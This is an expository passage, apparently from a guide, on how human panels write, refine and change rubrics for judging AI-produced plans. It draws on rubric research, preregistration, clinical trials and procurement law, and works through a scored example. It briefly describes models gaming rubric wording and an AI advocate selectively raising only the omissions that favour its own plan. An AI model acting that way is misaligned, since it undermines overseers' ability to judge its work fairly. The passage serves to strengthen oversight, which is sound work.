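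Even a decent rubric may fail when a panel must choose between two good plans, which is when the panel most needs it. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written from the prompt alone. The rubrics picked the better answer in 66.2 per cent of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3 per cent of pairs from a stronger one, with ties counted as errors. After the researchers refined the rubrics using four varied pairs of excellent answers, the figures rose to 69.8 and 47.9 per cent. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until the refined rubric required a mention of urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Plans that reach a panel have usually survived some screening, so the panel is more likely to face a choice between two good plans than between a good one and a bad one.

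Refining a rubric has diminishing returns. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI-written and expert-written rubrics ranked the same answers. First drafts already drew on sample answers, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.364. It rose to 0.408 after one round of refinement and 0.428 after two. The average rubric grew from 21 criteria to 31 in the first round. Cutting it back to 27, mainly by removing criteria that a weak or evasive answer could meet, improved the agreement further. More criteria are therefore not always better, and *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a method designed partly to discourage unnecessary ones.

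### Rubrics that change during training

The problem is worse when developers use a rubric to train a model, because its outputs change in response to the criteria. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) explains that every output may eventually satisfy a criterion, which then no longer separates good work from bad. A model can also learn to meet the wording of a criterion without achieving its purpose. *DR Tulu* (2025) adds that a rubric written without research can cover only what its author already knew.

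Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, started with human-written rubrics. At each training step, a separate language model compared answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version and added criteria for differences that the rubric had missed. The trained model won 55.0 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, against 46.4 per cent for a model trained with the human rubrics alone. On a harder test, Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 52.4 to 56.5 per cent. But answer length seems to explain much of the AlpacaEval gain, which shrank from 8.6 points to 2.4 (from 28.0 to 30.4 per cent) after a correction for length.

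The source of the new criteria also mattered. Adding a fixed list of generic requirements lowered the uncorrected AlpacaEval result to 44.4 per cent, while adding criteria drawn from one answer at a time raised it to only 48.1. Comparing two answers seems to make it easier to see what a rubric lacks, so a panel may learn more from reading practice plans in pairs.

Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. Write the true value of an answer as

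U = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂

where f₁ records which of the rubric's criteria the answer meets, f₂ does the same for the missing criteria, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. The rubric measures only w₁·f₁, so its error is w₂·f₂, which cannot exceed the total weight of the missing criteria. The resulting error in a training step is at most proportional to that total.

Omitting a criterion can change a close decision even if that criterion deserves little weight. In the first version of the running example, the AI plan led by 0.2 points and needed a lead of 0.5. Suppose the panel forgot staff workload, which deserved a tenth of the weight. If the AI plan is d points better on workload, its lead should have been 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × d. This reaches 0.5 when d is 3.2, so a moderate advantage on workload would have changed the decision.

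*RARE* (2026) offers a cleaner test of a single revision. The researchers continued training one partly trained model in two branches, one with the original rubric and one with a revised version. The revised rubric's advantage grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20. The effect is small, but the branches had the same starting point and data order, so the rubric very probably caused it. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that revision is also limited, because an evolving rubric adapts only to behaviour the model has already shown.

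These results are better evidence for looking at many outputs before fixing the criteria than for changing the criteria after exposure to an argument. Shen and colleagues refined their rubrics on sample answers generated for that purpose. Rezaei and colleagues did revise criteria in response to answers they were about to score, but they had a separate model make the revisions and told it to look for answers that were gaming the rubric. None of these studies let a system argue for changing the standard in its own favour, so they do not justify letting a panel rewrite its criteria whenever an AI system makes a good case.

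### Qualities that appear only in the work

Teachers faced this problem long before AI researchers. *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), by the education researcher Royce Sadler, describes two experiences that markers often report. Sometimes a piece of work seems brilliant, but its scores on the separate criteria add up to an ordinary result, or the reverse. At other times the marker notices an important quality that is not on the list of criteria.

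Sadler did not think better lists would solve this. A very large number of criteria might matter, and any rubric includes only some of them, chosen before anyone knows which qualities will be decisive in a particular piece of work. Criteria also overlap, and the quality of a whole need not equal the sum of its parts. He preferred that markers judge the work as a whole and then cite whichever criteria explain their judgment. The same difficulty could arise if an AI were asked for a plan to improve a process and showed that the organization could drop the process entirely. Scores for evidence, reversibility and cost might not capture the value of doing so.

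Sadler's remedy lets markers pick the criteria after reading the work, so they can justify nearly any verdict, as Uhlmann and Cohen's participants did when they favoured a male police chief. When the total and the overall impression disagree, the fault could lie in the rubric or in the reader. The impression deserves more suspicion when the work is by a skilled advocate than when it is a student essay. The research on formulas also counts against overall judgments, but it mostly concerned recurring cases with a measurable outcome. Sadler's argument is strongest for unusual work, where a panel has few past cases to learn from.

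### Listing reasons before choosing

Writing down reasons may distort judgment. In *Thinking Too Much*, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from 1st to 44th out of 45. Some students just rated the jams, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking. The average was 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to qualities that are easy to put into words, which are not always the ones that make a jam good.

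In a second experiment, students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others considered how every piece of information about every course affected them, which is similar to filling in a rubric. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Rating everything seemed to make the courses look more alike.

The jam experiment is a real warning, but it applies to advance criteria only indirectly, because the students analysed jams they had already tasted and were not asked to decide beforehand what makes a good jam. The experts who supplied the benchmark were trained to assess jams one characteristic at a time, so analysis seems to do less harm to people who know what to look for. An untrained person's feelings are also decent evidence about taste, but they are much weaker evidence than the contract about whether a plan would be cheap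 to reverse. The experiment should worry a panel most when it writes criteria for qualities such as how pleasant a text is to read, because members may list only the features they can name and leave out others they would have noticed while reading.

### The case against preregistration

*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues, 2020) argues that a statistical test can tell researchers something about a theory only if the statistical model represents the theory well. It argues that registering a test in advance does not strengthen a weak connection between model and theory, contrary to the frequent defense that preregistration makes tests more informative. Some defenders make the more modest claim that preregistration encourages researchers to think harder about their theories and methods, but Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect this to produce better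 ones.

The same reasoning applies to a panel. If a criterion has little to do with what the organization needs, setting it in advance does not make it better. The honour-society contest also supports the objection to the modest claim, since people who stopped to write their own rules did not become more accurate. The larger samples in the preregistered studies that van den Akker and colleagues examined are slight evidence against the objection.

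Daniël Lakens (2019), in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, argues for a narrower purpose, which is to let other people judge how severely a study tested a prediction. Preregistration does this by letting them see whether the researchers could have adjusted the analysis to get the answer they wanted. On this view, preregistration doesn't improve a bad theory, but it lets readers tell that the theory faced a fair test. Both sides can be right. A dated rubric helps an auditor find out whether the panel changed the standard, but it doesn't assure her that the standard was good.

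### Four kinds of error

Criteria written in advance can go wrong in four main ways, and a panel notices each by different signs. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to sort the changes that refinement made to their health rubrics, and the changes include examples of all four. The matching in the last column is approximate.

| Error | Example in a rubric for plans | Corresponding changes to the health rubrics |
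|---|---|---|
| A criterion is missing | Nothing covers the workload on staff | New penalties or prohibitions (6.6%), comparison with alternatives (5.9%) |
| A criterion is ambiguous | "Reversible" could mean that the organization can cancel the contract or that it can restore the old system | Specific requirements in place of vague language (6.2%) |
| The weights are wrong | Cost counts for 25 per cent in an organization that cannot exceed its budget | Different weights, finer scales or other scoring changes (8.9%) |
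| A criterion measures the wrong thing | The rubric counts pilot studies instead of asking what they found | A shift from superficial to substantive qualities (11.7%), acceptance of more than one approach (5.6%) |

A missing criterion is the error that an AI is most likely to expose honestly in its argument. The argument may include a harm or a benefit that members immediately recognize as important, and they can check whether it is real without accepting the rest of the case. The practitioners who added criteria for new kinds of bad output were correcting this error. Refining a rubric in *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) also corrected it. The rubric grew from five items to nine and began to cover whether a research proposal was feasible as well as whether it described its methods.

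When a criterion is ambiguous, graders disagree about what it means. Clarifying a term doesn't have to change what the panel wanted, but the choice between two readings can decide the result.

Wrong weights are harder to recognize because weights partly express what the organization values, and no AI output can prove that those values are wrong. An argument may still help members see a consequence of the weights that they had not understood, such as how much money they would spend for one point of reversibility. If members have no such new understanding but suddenly decide that cost matters more while reading about a very cheap plan, they are probably adjusting the weights to suit the plan.

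A criterion that measures the wrong thing can go unnoticed when graders agree. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, give the example of a rubric that asks for helpful, factual and clear answers. An AI judge using it may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return electronics when the shop's policy allows 30. When they rewrote criteria to close such gaps, the share of deliberately misleading answers that earned high scores fell from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent. Agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it did not reflect the improvement. Some criteria also separated answers clearly without identifying the better one. Length, for example, distinguished many pairs, but people preferred the answer it favoured only about half the time. A panel is more likely to discover this kind of error by examining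 an old plan that scored well and then failed than by checking again whether its members give the same marks.

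## Changing criteria after the argument has been read

A panel can correct a fault it finds in its rubric while practising on old plans, but the same correction is suspect during a real review, because the person who notices the fault has usually just read a persuasive case for one of the options.

Suppose the panel learns from the AI system's argument for the cheap plan that its rubric has no criterion for personal data. A dozen contractors can now open every customer's full record, while under the cheap plan each contractor would see only what a job requires. The members agree at once that the rubric should have covered this. They may well be right, but they would probably agree just as quickly if the argument had made a minor matter sound important.

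### Questions to ask about a proposed change

The panel can ask whether it would have accepted the change before reading the argument. Members' own answers are weak evidence, because a persuaded member may misremember her earlier opinion, like the people in Ebersole's anagram studies who adjusted their predictions after the fact. Documents that predate the review are more reliable. If the change adds a criterion on personal data, for example, and the organization already had a data protection policy or an older rubric covered the subject, the panel forgot something it cared about. If nobody had mentioned personal data until the AI system did, the case for adding the criterion is weaker.

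A legitimate criterion should also apply to every option on the same terms. "Does the plan limit records by job?" is based on the AI plan's design, so it would penalize other ways of protecting customers. "How many people can open a customer's full record, and why does each of them need it?" works for both plans. Even with a fairly worded criterion, the panel needs evidence about both plans. The AI system may have written two pages about data protection while nobody has written about it for the plan in use. In that case, the panel has to collect the missing information before it scores anything.

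Members can then ask whether they would still care about data protection if the scores were reversed, with the plan in use protecting data well and the AI plan protecting it badly. Anyone who would then call data protection a distraction wants the AI plan to win and has no real interest in the criterion. People can easily fool themselves about this, so it helps to have a member who prefers the plan in use ask the question.

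It also matters who proposed the change. A criterion can be sound even when an AI system has an interest in it, but that interest affects which omissions the panel learns about. If a rubric leaves out four things that matter, and two of them favour the AI plan, a system arguing for that plan has reason to mention only those two. The panel could then add two good criteria and make the rubric more biased. Whenever an advocate points out an omission, someone should look for others that the advocate had no reason to mention.

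If a change makes the rubric more lenient, the panel can check that bad work still fails. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Only 24 of the 4,002 flags raised by its AI graders pointed to real faults. The team loosened many of the rubrics, for example by requiring a fault to be unambiguous or to dominate the whole response. It also chose new grading models and had some graders judge a response several times, failing it only if every run failed it. The team then tried the new settings on 570 invented responses, each with a severe fault. The graders caught all 570, and 43 of their 88 flags on ordinary material were correct.

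Because the team changed three things, these figures do not isolate the effect of the looser wording. The severe faults were also deliberately obvious, so a subtle one could still go undetected. Even so, a panel can easily copy the method by keeping a few old plans that failed badly and checking that any revised rubric still rejects them.

### When a departure improves a test

Scientists face the same question when they find a fault in a preregistered plan. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Lakens argues that researchers should not treat every deviation as a problem, because a deviation can make a test less severe or more severe, and can also make the conclusion more valid. A test is severe if a false prediction would probably fail it. The table matches his five occasions for deviating with invented examples from a review of AI work.

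| Occasion | Example in a review |
|---|---|
| An unforeseen event | The main supplier for the plan in use goes bankrupt |
| An error in the recorded plan | The weights add up to 0.95 |
| Missing information | The rubric gives costs as a share of the annual budget but does not name the year |
| A violation of an untested assumption | The panel assumed that both plans would serve the same customers, and they would not |
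| A false supporting belief | The panel trusted a costing tool that turns out to leave out tax |

A panel can judge how a change affects severity by asking whether it makes it easier for a bad plan to pass. Accepting a supplier's letter in place of a contract makes it easier, while requiring a second trial site makes it harder. Adding a criterion on personal data could have either effect, depending on how the bad plan handles records. The better reason to add that criterion is validity, because the panel wants to know which plan would serve the organization best, and a rubric that ignores customers' data measures something narrower.

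Lakens wants researchers to report each deviation and assess how it affected both severity and validity. Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, explains how other scientists would check that assessment. They would consider what other analyses the researchers could plausibly have defended and what results those give. If every defensible choice leads to the same conclusion, the deviation did little harm.

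Rubin thinks this check misses part of the problem. A researcher may plan to compare two groups with Student's t-test, find that one group's results are much more spread out than the other's, and switch to Welch's t-test, which copes better with unequal spread. The switch is sensible, but other samples would have called for other sensible switches, and the procedure's false positive rate depends on all of them. The rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many different tests the researcher would have used across all possible samples.

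The danger is slight in this example, because Student's and Welch's tests on the same data usually agree. But Rubin is right that a panel that allows any reasonable exception cannot say how often it would approve a bad plan. He adds that strictly fixed plans suit settings such as factory quality control, where people already understand what they are testing. In five research fields he surveys, about three-quarters of preregistered studies deviated from their plans at least once. A panel should therefore expect to need changes and decide how to handle them before it sees the argument. It can then try that procedure on old cases, as it does with the rubric.

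What triggers a change also matters. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) distinguishes deviations that researchers make because a planned estimate turned out statistically significant from deviations that do not distort the conclusions. A panel that reopens its criteria only when the AI plan has lost lets the result determine when it looks for faults. If the panel would not have added personal data to the criteria after the AI plan won, it needs a better reason than the loss to add it now.

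### Changes before and after unblinding

In many clinical trials, the patients, doctors and analysts do not know who is receiving which treatment. Unblinding, when they find out, resembles an overseer's exposure to an AI argument, because someone who knows which treatment is ahead can choose an outcome that favours it. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, argues that a trial may change its endpoints, the outcomes it measures, if the decision does not depend on the trial's own data. To judge whether it does, he asks where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed interim data, and who is making the decision.

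Evans considers the last question the most important. He warns that sponsors, investigators and even the trial's data monitoring committee may be unsuitable, and suggests an outside committee that has seen none of the results. Combined figures can reveal the result. Suppose a trial has two equal groups and half of all patients are responding. Doctors who know that 30 per cent respond to the standard treatment can work out that about 70 per cent are responding to the new one. Investigators can also form an impression just from seeing their own patients. Likewise, a person who rules on a panel's criteria should not hear that "the result is close and it all depends on cost".

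*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on reporting randomized trials, includes an example of a change made at the right time. The trial's main outcome was death from any cause. In an analysis that concealed which group was which, a monitoring board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would be too small to reach a conclusion. The steering committee then kept the original outcome and added a second main one, death or admission to hospital for heart trouble. The added outcome was already one of the trial's secondary outcomes, so the committee had less freedom to invent one that suited it.

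It can be hard to establish afterwards when a criterion was changed. Critics of a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone noticed that a favourable combined outcome, survival without a heart attack or stroke, was missing from an earlier published list of the trial's outcomes. The investigators replied that they had added it after the trial began but had documented it in a revised plan before unblinding. Evans also describes a drawback of refusing a change. In the Physicians' Health Study, aspirin seemed unlikely to reduce total deaths but did appear to reduce heart attacks. The US Food and Drug Administration did not approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks because the study had not named them as its main outcome in advance.

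Under the CONSORT guidance, authors should report every major change, the reason for it and when it happened, because changes before and after unblinding can carry different risks of bias. In two older groups of trials, 62 per cent of 102 reports and 40 per cent of 48 had changed main outcomes, but none of the 150 reports mentioned a change. Under *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, researchers who use adaptive designs, which plan certain changes from the start, should report unplanned changes separately and make clear whether they had seen key trial information before making them.

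In *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025) recommend that a trial protocol state who can approve amendments, and that an independent party, such as an ethics committee, review any substantial one. Between 34 and 59 per cent of trials modify their protocol after its first approval. In industry trials, closer attention to the original protocol could have avoided a third to a half of the amendments, which is a good reason for a panel to practise before it fixes its rubric. Under the shorter *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, every version of the protocol should also include a list of dated changes.

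Psychologists draw a similar line at the moment they first see their data. The archive that published *Update your preregistration* lets researchers submit a new dated version before that moment and keeps the old one on record. Researchers describe later changes in a separate report of deviations. In *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton (2024) explain how to write such reports and argue that preregistration remains valuable when researchers document their deviations well.

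Statisticians can sometimes show that changing a trial's endpoint does no harm. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* sets out a method for controlling the rate of false positives when scientific opinion about the right endpoint shifts during a trial, as happened with COVID-19. The method assumes that nothing observed in the trial influenced the change. An AI system's argument about its own plan is part of the review, so a panel cannot rely on a similar guarantee unless someone outside the review independently decides whether to change the criteria.

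Critics may object to a change of criteria even when an independent panel makes it. ISCHEMIA, a seven-year heart disease trial, broadened its main outcome in January 2018, 11 months before its expected end. The original outcome was cardiovascular death or a non-fatal heart attack, and the new one added three other events, including admission to hospital for heart failure. According to *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial*, a 2012 version of the protocol had allowed an independent panel to change the outcome if too few patients overall had an event, but the full text of that version did not appear in the public registry until February 2018, after the change. The critics also note that the panel could have kept the original outcome and extended the trial, and that changes of endpoint often seem to favour the treatment being tested. A review panel can avoid the first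 complaint by recording its amendment procedure before it reads the argument, and can sometimes avoid the second by collecting more evidence under the old criteria.

### What public buyers may not change

Procurement law restricts how government officials can adjust the standard after sellers have argued for their own products. The leading European case on evaluation methods is the European Court of Justice's *TNS Dimarso* (2016). In 2012 the Flemish Region invited bids for a large housing survey and announced that quality and price would each count for half. The evaluation committee then rated quality as high, satisfactory or low, a scale the Region had not announced.

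| Bidder | Quality | Price of basic survey | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos Belgium | High | €913,570 | 1 |
| Significant GfK | High | €975,520 | 2 |
| Dimarso | High | €987,360 | 3 |
| New Information & Data | Low | €842,608 | 4 |

Dimarso challenged the award, objecting to the unannounced scale and to how the committee had applied the weights. Three bidders had the same quality rating, so only price separated them. A coarse scale can thus reduce a criterion's influence even while its official weight stays at 50 per cent.

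The Court found no general duty to publish the evaluation method in advance. But it confirmed that a buyer must make the criteria and their weights clear from the start, interpret them consistently and leave the weights unchanged throughout the procedure. A buyer also cannot apply sub-criteria that bidders have not seen. It may set weights within an announced criterion after the deadline for bids, but only if those weights do not alter the announced criteria, contain nothing that could have affected how bidders prepared their bids, and do not rest on anything likely to discriminate against one of them.

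11KBW's *Public contract award procedures* quotes the Court's ruling that, to avoid favouritism, a buyer cannot in principle set its evaluation method after opening the bids. Eubelius' *No general obligation to notify the evaluation method for tenders in advance* notes that this rule is not absolute. The Court's Advocate General had proposed presuming favouritism whenever a buyer chose its method after the deadline for bids, unless the buyer could prove otherwise.

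American federal law also requires agencies to evaluate proposals solely on the factors stated in the solicitation, the document that invites bids (41 U.S.C. § 3701). The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long required officials to amend the solicitation when the government's requirements change, even after proposals have arrived, and to start again if the change is so large that other firms would probably have bid had they known about it.

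By these standards, a panel could not add personal data to its rubric and carry on, because the new criterion changes the announced ones and would have affected what each side submitted. Procurement law is strict partly to protect bidders, and an AI system has no comparable claim to a contract. But giving both sides notice also makes the decision more accurate. The staff who run the current plan may know that half of those contractors lost their access last month, but have no reason to mention it unless asked.

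### Four ways to handle a change

A panel that thinks its criteria are wrong has four main options.

| Option | Effect on the present decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the change only to later cases | None | The panel may knowingly make a worse decision now |
| Ask an unexposed reviewer | The change counts if the reviewer accepts it | Delay, and the need to find someone who has read nothing |
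| Score under both versions | The panel sees whether the change matters | The panel still has to choose if the results differ |
| Restart with fresh overseers | A new panel decides under new criteria | All the reading and scoring happen twice |

Applying the change only to later cases prevents the present argument from influencing the standard used to judge it. This works well for frequent, low-stakes decisions, where one more imperfect result does little harm. It is unsuitable if the original criteria omitted a legal duty, since a panel cannot approve an unlawful plan just because its rubric was out of date. MagicSchool's team did something similar when it revised its rubrics after reviewing past flags and used them on later output. This gives the option some measured support from AI evaluation, although nobody was arguing for the output in that case.

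An unexposed reviewer, who has read neither the AI output nor the argument for it, should receive a neutral statement such as "The rubric compares two ways of running a customer service on evidence, reversibility and cost. Both handle personal data. Should the rubric cover this? If so, what should earn each score, how much should it weigh, and what else is missing?" The statement leaves out who raised the subject, which plan would benefit and how the plans have scored. Its wording may still carry a hint, because somebody who has read the argument has to report the gap. The log keeper can rewrite it, or add a few subjects nobody has proposed so that the reviewer cannot tell which one prompted the question. Clinical trials rely on such separation because of long practice and sound reasoning about bias, not because experiments have compared exposed and unexposed reviewers.

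Scoring under both versions takes little extra work once the new scores exist. The textbook chapter *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy* gives scientists similar advice. It supports adding unplanned analyses to show how firm a result is, but strongly discourages replacing the planned main analysis, because a researcher who sees that another version gives a better result will struggle not to switch. It allows exceptions if the researcher declares them. A panel should decide which version will count before anyone works out the new totals, so that it chooses based on the criteria rather than the result.

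A restart protects the decision best when the change is large. The new overseers agree on the revised rubric, and both sides supply information about the new criterion, before anyone reads the argument. If four members each spent six hours on the first review, the second takes another 24 hours of work, and a small organization may run out of people who have heard nothing. Evans describes a similar approach for very large trials, in which researchers use the first stage to choose endpoints and test them only on data collected afterwards. In statistics, the new data remove the original selection problem, but new overseers can still be misled by the same argument. If they learn that the rubric has a new criterion, they may also guess that one plan does well on it.

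None of the studies described so far has compared these options in the review of AI work. For a single important decision, it seems most sensible to have a reviewer who has not read the argument rule on the change, and to have a panel report the results under both the old and the new criteria. A restart is worthwhile if the reviewer finds several faults in the criteria, because the old scores are then weak evidence of which plan is better.

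### Personal data in the running example

The panel sends the neutral statement to a data protection officer in another department. She accepts the criterion and decides that personal data should count as much as cost. She also wants the original weights to keep their proportions. If the new weight is w, the weight on cost falls to 0.25 × (1 − w), so the two weights are equal when w = 0.20. The panel multiplies each original weight by 0.8.

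Two people who have not read the argument then score both plans on the new criterion, using documents about who can open which records. They give the AI plan a 7 and the current plan a 3.

| Criterion | Recorded weight | Revised weight | AI plan | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.40 | 0.32 | 6 | 6 |
| Reversibility | 0.35 | 0.28 | 3 | 8 |
| Cost | 0.25 | 0.20 | 9 | 4 |
| Personal data | – | 0.20 | 7 | 3 |
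| Total, recorded weights | | | 5.70 | 6.20 |
| Total, revised weights | | | 5.96 | 5.56 |

The ranking reverses, and the AI plan leads by 0.40. It still loses because it scores 3 on reversibility, below the floor of 4. Even without the floor, its lead would have been less than the required half point, though close enough for two more people to score both plans.

The AI plan's lead depends heavily on w, the new weight given to personal data. The lead is (1 − w) × (−0.5) + w × 4 = 4.5w − 0.5, which is zero when w is 0.11 and half a point when w is 0.22. A panel that knew this could easily persuade itself that personal data deserves a quarter of the total weight. The officer chose 0.20 without knowing either plan's scores.

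It matters just as much which criteria give up weight to make room for the new one:

| Source of the 0.20 | AI plan's lead |
|---|---|
| All criteria in proportion | 0.40 |
| Evidence only | 0.30 |
| Reversibility only | 1.30 |
| Cost only | −0.70 |

Proportional scaling preserves the trade-offs that the panel settled before reading the argument, so one point of reversibility is still worth 1.4 points of cost. If the weight for personal data came entirely from reversibility, an argument about personal data would also change that trade-off, without the panel having reconsidered it.

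The officer's search for other omissions could also have changed the result. She could have found that the rubric ignored staff workload, on which the plan in use scores 7 and the AI plan 3. If she had then split the new weight equally between the two subjects, their effects would have cancelled out, and the plan in use would have led by 0.40.

### What the report should say

Evans asks researchers to state what prompted a change, who made it, whether they had seen the data and what bias might have resulted. The panel's report can include the same information, along with the totals under both the original and the changed criteria.

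| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | We added personal data at a weight of 0.20 and multiplied the other weights by 0.8. We did not change the floor, the required lead or the rule for close results. |
| Reason | The rubric ignored how each plan handles customers' records, which our data policy already covers. |
| What prompted it | Members read about the omission in the AI system's argument on 3 March. |
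| Who decided | A data protection officer approved the change on 5 March. She had not read either plan or the argument and did not know any scores. We attach the statement we sent her. |
| New scores | Two people who had not read the argument scored personal data on 6 March, after the officer had fixed the weight. |
| Recorded criteria | Plan in use 6.20, AI plan 5.70. The AI plan fails the floor. |
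| Revised criteria | AI plan 5.96, plan in use 5.56. The AI plan fails the floor. |
| Possible bias | The AI system had an interest in raising this omission and none in raising others. The officer looked for more and found none. |
| Decision | We will keep the plan in use and review contractors' access to its records. |
| What would reopen it | The supplier signs a contract on the terms in its letter. |

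The panel set the floor to rule out plans this hard to undo, and the AI plan's better protection of personal data does not make it easier to undo. The report should therefore not describe it as a better plan blocked by a technicality. The objection about contractors' access is still valid, and the organization can act on it without adopting the AI plan.

If the supplier signs, the AI plan's reversibility score rises to 6. The plan would then lead by 0.55 under the recorded criteria and by 1.24 under the revised ones. It would clear the floor and the required lead under both, but its lead under the recorded criteria would still be small enough to require two more scorers.
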